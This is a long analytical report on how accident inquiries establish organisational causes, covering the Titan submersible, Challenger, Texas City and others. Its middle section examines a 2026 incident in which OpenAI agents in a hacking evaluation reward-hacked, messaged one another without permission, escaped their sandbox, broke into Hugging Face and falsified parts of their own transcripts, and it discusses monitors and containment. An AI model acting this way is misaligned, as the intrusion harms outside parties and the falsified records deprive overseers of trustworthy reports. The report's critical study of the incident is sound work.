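- asking the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency, to make its voluntary guidelines for passenger submersibles mandatory

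In these recommendations, the Marine Board did not ask any company to improve its safety culture. OceanGate no longer had a safety culture to improve, and an outside check on the hull would protect passengers even if a future chief executive ignored his staff. The Board also wanted to give inventors a lawful way to operate. Industry leaders had told it that the 150-foot limit discouraged new passenger operations and might encourage companies to avoid inspection.

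The quickest reform closed the gap in which Lochridge's complaint was lost. By the time the report came out, OSHA was sending such complaints to a shared Coast Guard mailbox that duty staff monitor, and the Coast Guard had set up procedures for tracking them. The larger reforms depend on a formal response from the Coast Guard's commandant. In July 2026, the document library on the U.S. Coast Guard's *Titan Submersible Marine Board of Investigation* page still listed none.

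In October 2025 the NTSB recommended that the Coast Guard commission an expert study, write regulations based on it, update the 1993 guidance and seek a mandatory international standard. Transport Canada issued a bulletin in April 2026 setting out requirements for passenger submersibles, but the TSB pointed out that bulletins are not enforceable and asked for binding rules. These would cover any crewed submersible that is registered in Canada, operates in Canadian waters or uses a Canadian support ship. The last condition would have covered the Titan's dives in international waters. As of June 2026 the IMO's 2001 guidelines were still voluntary unless a country wrote them into law.

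## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face breach, 2026

No government appointed a commission after AI agents broke out of a test at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in July 2026, whereas three government bodies investigated the loss of the Titan. Most of what the public knows about the breakout comes from OpenAI and researchers it invited in. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that works through a task in many steps without a person approving each one. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit security weaknesses, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability. The agents were supposed to work alone and without free internet access, but they exchanged messages, left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. There they obtained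 credentials and copied private code.

### What staff knew and when

OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August 2026, gives enough dates to reconstruct the main decisions that people at the company made.

| Date in 2026 | What staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | A team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and some forbidden internet access | Did not shut the work down |
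| 27 June | A security alert led responders to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service | Took the service offline, then rebuilt it with tighter restrictions |
| 7 July | They had blocked the weakness they knew about | Resumed the evaluations |
| 10 to 13 July | Nothing yet of the breach at Hugging Face | Let the evaluations continue |
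| 16 and 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a breach by an unknown attacker | Asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 to 21 July | A new alert led them to evidence that their own agents were responsible | Stopped ExploitGym, told Hugging Face and then the public |
| 23 to 29 July | Related models were still running elsewhere in the company | Shut them down, stopped training, and found one last version on 29 July |

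The agents got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, 46 days after the first sign, two weeks after the June alert and four days after the restart.

Responders had identified the message board by 27 June, but OpenAI says its existence was "not apparent" to the leaders who handled the compromise a week later. At least two groups of employees had therefore seen agents communicating without permission, and the people leading the response either did not hear of it or did not understand what it meant. The Rogers Commission, which took sworn testimony, established that Stanley Reinartz had chosen not to pass on the argument about Challenger's O-rings, but nobody has published an explanation of where the information stopped at OpenAI.

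The June decision is easy to judge too harshly, because a test of hacking ability sets off security alerts even when it is going well, and on-call staff could have taken this alert for a routine one. The restart on 7 July is harder to defend, because staff had just discovered that agents were running an internal service as administrators. Staff repaired the weakness they knew about, but by 8 July agents had found another way to the internet. Similarly, NASA's Jared Isaacman faulted the early Starliner investigations for stopping at the proximate cause.

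OpenAI's two accounts, published on the same day, differ slightly on the early signals. The technical report says that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response", while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary for general readers, says that they "should have". The summary also concedes that weaknesses in escalating early warnings contributed to the incident. This is a clear admission of an organisational cause, but it takes up two paragraphs of a long document about models and security.

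### What each investigation covered

OpenAI's investigators focused on how the models had been trained and which safeguards were missing. They found that training had rewarded agents for reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The more elaborate kinds became more common during a training run that contributed to the unreleased model behind most of the breach.

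They also found that the hardest tasks caused most of the trouble. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one (0.93/198 divided by 0.07/700). Some of the 198 may have had no solution. The agents seldom gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to look for a way round the test.

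OpenAI had monitors that read the reasoning its models write out as they work, but it did not use them on these evaluations. The company says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably too favourable, since engineers had improved the monitors using lessons from this incident. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had stopped the run, and staff had let it continue after the alert of 27 June.

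The outside review came from METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits. The reviewers had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 1,200 agents had used the main message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

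OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first signs in May and the shutdowns. The decisions of 27 June and 7 July fell within those dates, but the review's seven questions were all about the agents and their tasks. Its scope excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and OpenAI's plans for repair.

Wijk and colleagues took no payment for their review, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The reviewers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions without a note in the text. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected "judgment calls" in the drafting. They interviewed only nine people in depth, all OpenAI researchers, mainly about what the agents had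 done and how to read the data, whereas the Baker panel at BP interviewed hundreds.

The three reviewers had far too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models involved in the breach. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, report that Ryan Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation". Greenblatt also said that the team's understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" on the last visit, when OpenAI supplied a much fuller set of transcripts. OpenAI had originally planned a single two-day visit, and a review that ended there would probably have got the agents' aims wrong.

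The outside review by Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because many already had an answer and expected the scorer to reject it. OpenAI's technical report instead describes agents trying to steal the answers to their tasks. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check the agents expected, so the attack gained them nothing.

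In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and two colleagues at Princeton University's technology policy centre (2026) used the same published record to make a case against OpenAI's management. They describe a 64-day sequence of operational failures, from the first sign on 26 May to the last shutdown on 29 July. They did no interviews, and their timeline makes the company look somewhat worse than the evidence does. Their entry for 27 June mentions the 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages, but those figures come from a message board that agents set up on 8 July, after the rebuild, and the responders in June had seen something smaller. The 64 days also run ten days past 19 July, when staff began stopping the evaluation that had led to the breach.

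### Misaligned agents or operational failures

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims or uses means that its developers did not intend. OpenAI's summary lists four patterns of misalignment that contributed to the breach: reward hacking, persistence at tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* argues that the event was a case of a misaligned AI going rogue, and that anyone who plays it down as something else is missing the point.

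Nguyen and colleagues reject the terms "misaligned" and "rogue". They hold that a model's behaviour results from human decisions, and that an investigator who starts with that behaviour risks making the company's defence for it. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, takes a similar view. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she blames the company for "sidelining very basic engineering practices" and says that talk of the models' intent lets it avoid responsibility.

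The title of the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's rogue agents are a normal accident* suggests a third explanation. "Normal accident" is Charles Perrow's term for a failure that a complicated, tightly connected system will produce sooner or later, however carefully people run it. The article quotes an OpenAI vice president, Dean Ball, who found it troubling that agents had operated "undetected for weeks". But the company's report shows that staff detected the unauthorised communication in May and again in June. They had several chances to stop the accident, so it is a poor example of an unavoidable one.

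The transcripts give some unusually direct support to the misalignment explanation, because the agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked. Investigators of industrial accidents have to infer what people were thinking from memos and later testimony. Some agents recorded that the attack was outside their task and probably unauthorised, and then took part, while others declined to. The agents also experimented with falsifying their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts contain small falsified passages. The reviewers found no sign of larger tampering.

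One experiment that would help to separate the explanations is to keep the model the same and change its conditions. OpenAI tried this and found that the model's tendency to break into infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when it has the instructions and software that ChatGPT's users get. This supports the critics, because those protections already existed. But a hundredfold reduction, applied crudely to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, would still leave about seven, and one capable agent might be enough to cause a breach.

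The other experiment would put a different model in the same poorly guarded environment. This model would be equally capable, but its training would never have rewarded cheating. If it almost always stayed inside the environment, training would be the main cause. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the unreleased model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, but that split also depends on how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched. Outsiders cannot run the experiment. The reviewers could not use the unreleased model, and OpenAI has since restricted access to it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR now wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents.

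Experiments on models cannot show whether management was at fault. To judge that, an investigator would need staff messages about the alerts, the rules staff were supposed to follow, and a count of similar alerts that had proved harmless. The advice OpenAI's responders gave on 27 June would look reasonable if they had seen a hundred such alerts that spring and all were harmless, but careless if this was the first. The Rogers Commission had to count the undamaged flights for the same reason.

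Even so, the evidence already supports an explanation that combines the agents' training, which helps to explain why they tried to get out, with staff decisions that gave them so long to succeed. A better-behaved model would probably have stayed inside the weak environment, and stopping the evaluation in June or leaving it off in July would have prevented this attack. Nguyen and colleagues say there is no evidence that the agents were uncontrollable. On 19 July, responders began shutting the evaluation down within six hours of the alert, which supports that view.

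Misalignment does not excuse the company either, since OpenAI chose the training that rewarded cheating. The choice of explanation matters more for deciding what to repair than for assigning blame. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone will not prevent such incidents as agents become more capable. If they are right, a company that fixed only its alerts and sandboxes would have to fix them again for each new model.

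### Schedule, staffing and the power to stop a run

No published investigation has examined OpenAI's schedule. Staff resumed the evaluations two days after they found the compromise, perhaps because they were in a hurry or because they thought they had solved the problem. To show production pressure, an investigator would need the timetable for Astra, the model OpenAI was preparing to release, and any messages about what a longer stop would have delayed. After the breach, OpenAI paused training on its latest models intended for release, and in late August it was still holding back its largest planned run. It says the work has come at "significant cost and delays to frontier research". This shows that a stop can be expensive and slow research, but it isn't evidence that anyone weighed those effects in early July.

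Staffing is also unclear, though the dates of the alerts suggest that weekend cover may have mattered. The alert of 27 June came on a Saturday, and those of 5 July, during the Independence Day weekend, and 19 July came on Sundays. Staff decisions may have depended on how many people were on call, what they knew about AI agents and whether they could reach a specialist. OpenAI says that recognising this kind of behaviour can require people from several specialist teams, and it now plans to specify which teams must respond.

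The most important of the three questions is who could stop a run. On 27 June the on-call staff "advised" that stopping was not required, but OpenAI has not said whom they advised or whether they could have stopped the run themselves. In its plan of action, OpenAI promises to "clarify decision rights" over pausing work and approving a restart, so those rights were probably unclear before.

One of OpenAI's new rules shifts the burden of proof to the people who want to continue, who did not bear it at Thiokol in 1986. When a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, the responders are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule would probably have stopped the run on 27 June if a monitor had classed that alert as severe enough, because the responders had confirmed that the activity was real.

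OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing the process and working practices that had shaped its response. Outsiders therefore know almost nothing about how its staff reasoned, though they know a good deal about how the agents did.

### Three dismissals

People who worked at OpenAI could answer many of these questions, but a dispute that began a few weeks later may make them less willing to. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They say the company used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company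 as describing a "breach of trust".

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece (Koch et al., 2026), gives more of the researchers' side. Korbak had been a point of contact for one of the outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face breach. Balesni had helped broker a commitment among AI companies to keep their models' reasoning comprehensible, and says he was told he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email, which an error by OpenAI's IT staff had left available to her, and reported it within minutes. All three deny dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required.

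Koch helps whistleblowers and takes the researchers' side, but the two sides' accounts overlap more than their tone suggests. Both concern the handling of confidential information and, at least for Balesni, contact with outside organisations. The sides disagree about whether that conduct was permitted and whether it was the real reason for the dismissals. OpenAI could support its case by showing what each researcher disclosed and how it had treated other employees who did the same, but it has published no such evidence. The researchers have nothing like the recording and dismissal letter that supported David Lochridge's account of why OceanGate dismissed him.

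Nguyen and colleagues write that the three had raised alarms about OpenAI's internal processes, but in the published accounts none of them says that OpenAI dismissed them for objecting to the run in June or the restart in July. The dismissals came long after the breach and cannot have caused it, but they may affect what investigators learn about it. *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) reports that the researchers warned of a "chilling" effect on other employees. Balesni and Korbak said in their first interview that they had put safety ahead of the company's short-term interests (Roose and Newton, 2026, *Fired OpenAI researchers say independent safety audits aren't going well*). An employee who saw the evaluators' contact dismissed will probably be more careful about what to tell the next evaluator.

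### The official probes

Official investigators can demand evidence beyond what OpenAI offered the reviewers it invited. They may also find more incidents than OpenAI first described. Koch lists later reports of OpenAI agents intruding on a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and US government websites, and says the company kept at least one incident quiet for weeks.

- **US Senate.** Josh Hawley, a Republican, chairs a subcommittee of the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in September. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, reports that Hawley asked 16 questions, with answers due by 1 October, and called it reckless to continue testing after the behaviour had been detected. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI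 startup* (2026) describes separate queries from other lawmakers.
- **Federal Trade Commission.** CBS News (October 2026), in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, reports that the agency confirmed subpoenas to both companies over possible breaches of consumer protection law. Later that month the agency was also seeking testimony from people at AI companies.
- **State attorneys general.** Fifteen of them told OpenAI in August to preserve all records of the breach, according to Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*. In November Nguyen and colleagues also listed individual inquiries in California, Alabama, Montana and Florida.
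- **European Commission.** By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Reuters (December 2026), in an account of a Bloomberg report, says that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December.

None of these bodies has published findings. Hawley's complaint comes closest to addressing the decisions of 27 June and 7 July. The Federal Trade Commission is examining whether the companies treated consumers unfairly or deceptively, and it could decide that without establishing who let the run continue. The European Commission may have trouble applying the EU's AI Act to the tests, because some lawyers think a research exemption excludes them (*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, The Next Web, October 2026).

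## How inquiries prove an organisational cause, and how well the proof holds

The outside reviewers of the Hugging Face breach had detailed transcripts of what the AI agents did, but almost nothing that OpenAI's managers had written. In the earlier cases, the best-proved organisational findings rest on records that people inside the companies made before the failures. Boeing's employees wrote in 2013 meeting minutes why they wanted to play down MCAS, and OceanGate's chief executive recorded his argument with David Lochridge. Without such records, a commission depends more on what people say after the failure.

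In *The Investigation of Safety Management Systems and Safety Culture*, French and Steel (2017) draw on their work at RAIB, Britain's rail accident investigator, to list the weaknesses of each kind of evidence. The examples in the table come from the cases already described.

| Evidence | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Written procedures | The Titan's safety manual | They do not show what people actually did |
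| Management papers | Boeing's minutes about MCAS | They record only part of what people said |
| Operating records | O-ring damage on earlier Shuttle flights | They are often incomplete or inaccurate |
| Earlier audits | BP's audits of its refineries | The audit system may be part of the problem |
| Interviews with senior managers | The generals in the Nimrod Review | The accident affects their answers, and they also represent their organisation |
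| Interviews with other staff | Starliner's engineers | Their relations with their managers affect their answers |
| Surveys after an accident | The Baker panel's survey at BP | The accident may have changed people's attitudes |

Commissions also differed in how they took testimony. The Rogers Commission questioned named witnesses under oath, mostly in public, so readers could compare Boisjoly's account of the teleconference with Mulloy's. The Starliner team quoted people anonymously, which probably made them franker about the shouting, but outsiders cannot tell whether ten complaints came from ten people or three. Documents such as budget papers help with either method, because questioning does not change what they contain.

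### Three models of how accidents happen

Investigators also need a model of how an organisation produces an accident. The psychologist James Reason pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese in a row. Each slice is a safeguard, such as an alarm, a procedure or a relief valve, and each has holes. Some holes are active failures, the mistakes people make on the day. Others are latent conditions, such as thin staffing or a poor design, which managers may have created years before. An accident happens when the holes line up and a hazard passes through every slice. The investigator works backwards, listing the safeguards that should have stopped the accident, then finding out why each one failed and which earlier decisions had weakened it. *Accident investigation* (Dien, Dechy and Guillaume, 2012) describes a method called Tripod, which turns this model into a procedure with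 11 categories of latent failure.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, developed a chart called an AcciMap that extends beyond the organisation. Its six levels are, from top to bottom, government, regulators, company management, operational management, the events of the accident, and the equipment and surroundings. The investigator places the accident near the bottom, then adds each decision that shaped it, at the level where somebody made it. The investigator draws an arrow from each decision to whatever it influenced, so the same chart can include a budget set at headquarters and a stuck valve.

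Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who served on the Baker panel, treats safety as a problem of control. In her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an organisation is a hierarchy of controllers, which may be people, committees or computers. A controller gives instructions to the level below, receives feedback about the results, and acts on a picture of the situation that may be wrong. An accident can therefore involve software that worked exactly as its designers intended, as MCAS did. Her procedure for investigating accidents with this model, CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), has five steps:

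1. Identify the loss, the hazard that led to it, and the limits that people had to enforce to prevent it.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who controlled what and what feedback they received.
3. Ask what each controller did, what they believed at the time, and why it seemed reasonable to them.
4. Look for faults that affect the whole structure, such as poor communication or changes that nobody reviewed.
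5. Recommend better controls and feedback.

At Texas City, the hazard was flammable liquid escaping near people. The control room operator controlled the level in the tower using a gauge that read far too low. BP's executives controlled budgets and relied on injury rates, which looked good while leaks became more common. A CAST analysis would show that the operator and the executives both lacked a working measure of what they were supposed to control, and it would therefore recommend better measures at both levels.

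An investigator using Reason's model would focus on the failed safeguards: the gauge, the missing second operator, the open stack and the short distance to the trailers. The remedies would be repairs, more staff, a flare and a rule on where to put trailers. On an AcciMap, arrows would run from headquarters' demand for a 25% cost reduction down to the training cuts, and the chart would also include OSHA's practice of inspecting sites with high injury rates.

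All of these analyses use facts that the CSB established, and they don't contradict one another. They emphasise different things, which affects what people repair. None of them tests whether a supposed cause made a difference. If every accident is by definition a failure of control, we learn little from finding such a failure. The models are more useful for deciding where to look for evidence than for judging how strong it is.

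### What investigators look for, and where they stop

In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009), Jonas Lundberg and colleagues examined eight investigation manuals and found that all of them used "complex linear" models, in which several factors combine along a path to the accident. They concluded that the causes an investigation finds reflect the assumptions of its model, and that investigators typically turn those causes into specific problems to fix. For example, a Tripod investigation will tend to find causes that fit Tripod's 11 categories. The principle is plausible, but the researchers studied manuals rather than actual investigations. A more direct test would have several teams investigate the same accident using different models.

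Many investigators have no formal model. Dien and colleagues describe a 2001 survey of 49 organisations in 15 European countries, in which most said they had no particular method of investigation. These investigators still have assumptions, which are harder to examine because nobody has written them down. Goodwin and colleagues cite research showing that inquiry reports rarely refer to theories of organisations, although the reports do use ideas such as "culture" and "drift". They also warn that legal methods direct attention towards individual responsibility, which may help explain why two barristers, Hidden and Haddon-Cave, named so many people.

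Any cause has earlier causes, so investigators must decide where to stop tracing them. Rasmussen observed that they tend to stop when the evidence runs out, when they reach a familiar cause that seems an adequate explanation, or when they reach one they know how to fix. The first is a good reason, but the other two are more arbitrary, because a signalling engineer and an economist are familiar with different causes and know how to fix different ones, so they will stop in different places.

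Where an investigator stops tracing causes affects which organisational factors it finds. French and Steel counted the factors in RAIB's 124 full investigations between 2012 and 2016. Staff competence was a significant factor in 33 of them, safety culture in 9, and policy or the allocation of management responsibilities in 6. Companies' safety goals were a factor in none. French and Steel explain that policy statements are usually too general to link to a particular accident, and that RAIB regards goals as a matter for companies and their regulator. The absence of goals from the findings therefore reflects RAIB's view of its job and is not evidence that goals are harmless. The CSB, by contrast, traced the Texas City explosion to a cost target.

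French and Steel also describe a reanalysis that moved the starting point of an investigation. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people, while a Swiss air traffic controller was working alone and technicians were maintaining his radar. The original German investigation had covered staffing, training and safety culture. In 2004 a researcher named Johnson extended the timeline to include the planning of the maintenance. He concluded that short staffing was only part of the cause, because nobody had properly assessed the risks of working with reduced radar. He made 17 more recommendations.

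Dien and colleagues think most investigation tools start too close to the accident. They prefer the approach of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which went back 22 years to the first Shuttle launch. Going back that far can reveal a slow decline that a narrower inquiry would miss. But documents are scarcer and memories poorer for decisions made decades ago.

### Judging a decision after the disaster

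Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an outcome was after learning of it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in experiments published in 1975. He gave people short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some groups how the event had ended, giving each a different outcome, and told others nothing. He then asked how likely the various outcomes had been. People who had been told an outcome rated it as more likely than those told nothing, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

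In 1995 the legal scholars Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested a judgement closer to an inquiry's. They asked some people whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood, and about a quarter said yes. Others were told that the city had declined the precautions and a flood had followed, and more than half of them judged the city negligent. Warning people about hindsight bias made no significant difference, so commissions may get little protection from reminders like the one Hidden gave himself at Clapham.

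Reiman and Rollenhagen, who study safety management, write that people may explain a major accident in a way that fits the theory of safety they already held, so the accident never counts against the theory.

Since warnings prove so little, a commission has to look for evidence that hindsight cannot easily distort. This could be a standard set in advance, such as Stockton Rush's own rule about noise from the hull, or a warning from before the failure, such as the Texas City business plan that predicted a death. Even then, investigators know the outcome when they choose which documents to quote. Boeing's records ran to hundreds of thousands of pages, and some must contain worries about parts that never failed.

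A commission could reduce the problem further by giving independent engineers the file as it stood before the accident, mixed with files from similar projects that went well, and asking which projects they would have stopped. Nobody did this in these cases. It would be expensive, and after a famous disaster it might be hard to find engineers who would not recognise the file.

### When "culture" explains the accident it came from

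Explanations based on culture can easily become circular. In *Can we examine safety culture in accident investigations, or should we?* (2015), Barry Strauch, who worked for the NTSB but was writing in his own name, quotes an editorial complaining that "it has become convenient for investigators" to blame an inadequate safety culture.

RAIB's report on a steam train that passed a red signal at Wootton Bassett is more careful. The investigators found that the operator had broken its own rules in many ways, and said that the number and gravity of the breaches "strongly suggest" a weak safety culture. The breaches are evidence apart from the passed signal, so the reasoning is not circular. But the operator would have to correct them whether or not anyone described them as signs of a weak safety culture.

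A survey could measure culture separately from an accident, but its timing can distort the answers. Strauch describes research by Antonsen, who surveyed workers on an offshore platform before and after an accident there and interviewed more than 150 people. The first survey missed problems that emerged later, because workers believed that people followed procedures and reported incidents far more reliably than they did. Good survey results may therefore reflect complacency, and bad results collected after a disaster may be a reaction to it.

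In a study cited by Strauch, Morrow and colleagues compared staff surveys on safety culture at American nuclear power plants with records of unplanned shutdowns and inspection findings. Plants with better survey results tended to have fewer problems, though the relationship was only moderate. So culture, or something closely related to it, varies with safety across plants, but this does not establish that it caused any particular accident.

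The sociologist Andrew Hopkins defends inquiries as a way of studying organisational culture. Researchers usually survey employees or observe them for a long time, but he argues that the material assembled after a major accident can also show how an organisation's culture works. His argument is strongest when a commission can compel evidence that a researcher could only request. Strauch's proposal, which is compatible with this argument, is that investigators should identify specific errors by the organisation, show how they led to the accident, and only then draw inferences about culture. In BP's case, investigators would start with the bonus scheme. After it stopped rewarding process safety repairs, staff completed a smaller share of them on time, and readers can check this without agreeing on a definition of culture.

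### Who chooses the question

An inquiry's sponsor can influence its conclusions through the limits it sets, without contacting the panel. OpenAI confined its outside review to 18 days and to questions about the agents and their tasks. The Baker panel's charter at BP barred it from investigating the causes of the explosion. In Britain, ministers alone decide whether to hold a public inquiry, even into institutions they are responsible for. According to a July 2026 report described in the Nuffield Foundation's *New report urges overhaul of UK public inquiries system*, ministers often wait until an inquiry is "politically expedient". Goodwin and colleagues add that the chair shapes the result by choosing which evidence to include and how to comment on it.

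An inquiry's sponsor does not necessarily get what it wants. Haddon-Cave criticised the ministry that had appointed him, and NASA published a harsh report on itself. A witness told a UK parliamentary committee that people had feared ministers would use their powers under the Inquiries Act to interfere, but that this had not happened. Even a completely independent panel, however, can be given a question that leaves out the most awkward decisions.

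Governments may also gain less from appointing inquiries than cynics suppose. *If They Get It Right* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2006) reports two online experiments in which 474 British citizens read about a harmful drug that the health department had approved. In one experiment, half the readers also learned that the minister had appointed a judge to investigate, and they blamed the minister as much as the other readers did. *Scything the grass* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2007) compares 40 British controversies between 1984 and 2003. Media attention faded no faster when the government appointed an inquiry than when it did not.

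The other experiment tested whether readers trusted an inquiry's verdict. Each read a conclusion from either a judge's inquiry or a politician, which either cleared the department or criticised it.

| Source | Credibility when clearing the department (out of 10) | Credibility when criticising it (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's inquiry | 4.13 | 6.22 |
| Politician | 3.85 | 3.77 |

Readers trusted the inquiry much more than a politician only when the inquiry was critical. This gives a panel that cares about its reputation a reason to find fault, so public confidence in a damning report is poor evidence that the report is right. The result may depend on the story, since readers thought the criticism more accurate whoever made it. But Sulitzeanu-Kenan found a real parallel in Lord Hutton's inquiry into the death of the weapons expert David Kelly. The press praised Hutton's independence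 until his 2004 report largely cleared the government, and then ridiculed him.

### The programmes that did not fail

The Committee on Standards in Public Life's *When something goes wrong it is often the case that someone knew* (2025) finds the same themes in several recent British inquiries, including unheeded concerns and a defensive culture. This repetition doesn't prove that these features cause disasters, because they might also be common in organisations that never had one, and governments seldom appoint commissions to study those.

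Invented figures show how misleading this can be. Suppose 90% of failed programmes had been under production pressure, but so had 80% of sound ones. Finding production pressure then multiplies the odds of failure by 0.90/0.80, or 1.125. Now suppose managers had overruled a written objection to the part that mattered in only 30% of failed programmes and 5% of sound ones. Finding an overruled objection then multiplies the odds by six.

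| Finding | Failed programmes | Sound programmes | Odds multiplied by | Chance of failure, if 10% of all programmes fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 11% |
| Overruled written objection | 30% | 5% | 6 | 40% |

A researcher who read only the reports on failures would see 90% and 30%, and would conclude that production pressure was the more important warning sign, although in this example it is nearly useless for telling failing programmes from successful ones.

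A commission can argue that its job is to explain one failure. If minutes show that a deadline led a manager to skip a test, and the test would have found the fault, then pressure contributed to that failure even if many other programmes survived similar pressure. This is a good argument, and it is why evidence about particular decisions matters. But commissions also advise other organisations, and they need to compare failures with successes before they can claim that pressure is dangerous in general. Some have made this comparison within a single case, as the Rogers Commission did when it counted undamaged flights as well as damaged ones.

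Reader and Gillespie (2024), in *Investigating the role of organizational culture in corporate scandals*, used software to measure how prominent language about targets and pressure was in anonymous online reviews that employees of 218 large European companies wrote in 2016 and 2017. They then searched the news for scandals between January 2018 and June 2020 and found them at 48 of the companies. The person identifying the scandals did not know the companies' scores. A pressure score one standard deviation higher was associated with odds of a scandal about 2.9 times as high (95% confidence interval roughly 1.4 to 6.3). A second measure of scandals, based on Wikipedia, gave a similar result, but a third, based on Google searches, showed no link.

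This design avoids hindsight and does not look only at failures, but part of the link may reflect differences between banking and other trades. Banks and other financial companies accounted for 16 of the 48 scandals, the words the software looked for included "bonus" and "rewards", and the analysis grouped financial companies with consumer businesses. Most of the scandals also involved matters such as mis-selling and money laundering, which may have different causes from an explosion.

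### How problems went uncorrected in 54 British inquiries

In *Problems in dealing with problems*, the largest comparison of inquiries on this subject, Hald, Gillespie and Reader (2025) studied why organisations fail to correct problems they could have known about. They used language-processing software and close reading to analyse the reports of 54 British public inquiries published between 1990 and 2020. They found breakdowns in noticing problems, understanding what they meant, and acting to prevent harm. These breakdowns were spread across the organisations and let the original problems grow until the institution failed. The researchers argue that an organisation needs feedback strong and clear enough to make it admit that its way of handling problems is defective.

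The three stages fit several of the earlier cases. OceanGate noticed the bang on Dive 80 but misunderstood it, whereas NASA's headquarters knew about the O-ring erosion and kept flying the shuttle. But an organisation that noticed, understood and fixed its problems would probably never have had an inquiry, so the study cannot show how often sound organisations have the same breakdowns. It also relies on what inquiries chose to write, and an inquiry that expects to find unheeded warnings will probably report them.

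*Corrective culture*, a doctoral thesis (Hald, 2023), partly avoids the second difficulty by using 11,004 emails that employees of the energy company Enron sent to their superiors before it collapsed. Hindsight therefore did not affect what the employees wrote. They commonly raised concerns, but they were often misinformed and rarely got an answer. Managers at healthy companies also leave plenty of emails unanswered, so a researcher would need the same count from such a company to judge how unusual Enron's lack of replies was.

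There is even less research on how inquiries reach their conclusions. Of the 57 works that Goodwin and colleagues reviewed, only two studied inquiries through the people working in them. Most of what researchers know comes from the published reports, in which inquiries naturally present their own methods as sound.

### Schedule, budget, dissent and culture

A commission may have excellent proof that a condition existed but poor proof that it affected a decision. The four explanations that recur in these cases differ considerably in how well commissions have proved each point.

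| Explanation | Proof that the condition existed | Proof that it affected a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule | Usually strong, from launch dates, production rates and overtime | Often weak, because overconfidence would explain the same decision |
| Budget | Usually strong, from dated papers with amounts | Varies: strong for Texas City's open stack, weaker for the Nimrod safety case |
| Dissent | Strong when someone objected in writing or on a recording | Often strong, because the objection concerned the decision itself |
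| Culture | Moderate at best, from surveys and patterns of conduct | Usually weak, because it is hard to separate from the decisions it is supposed to explain |

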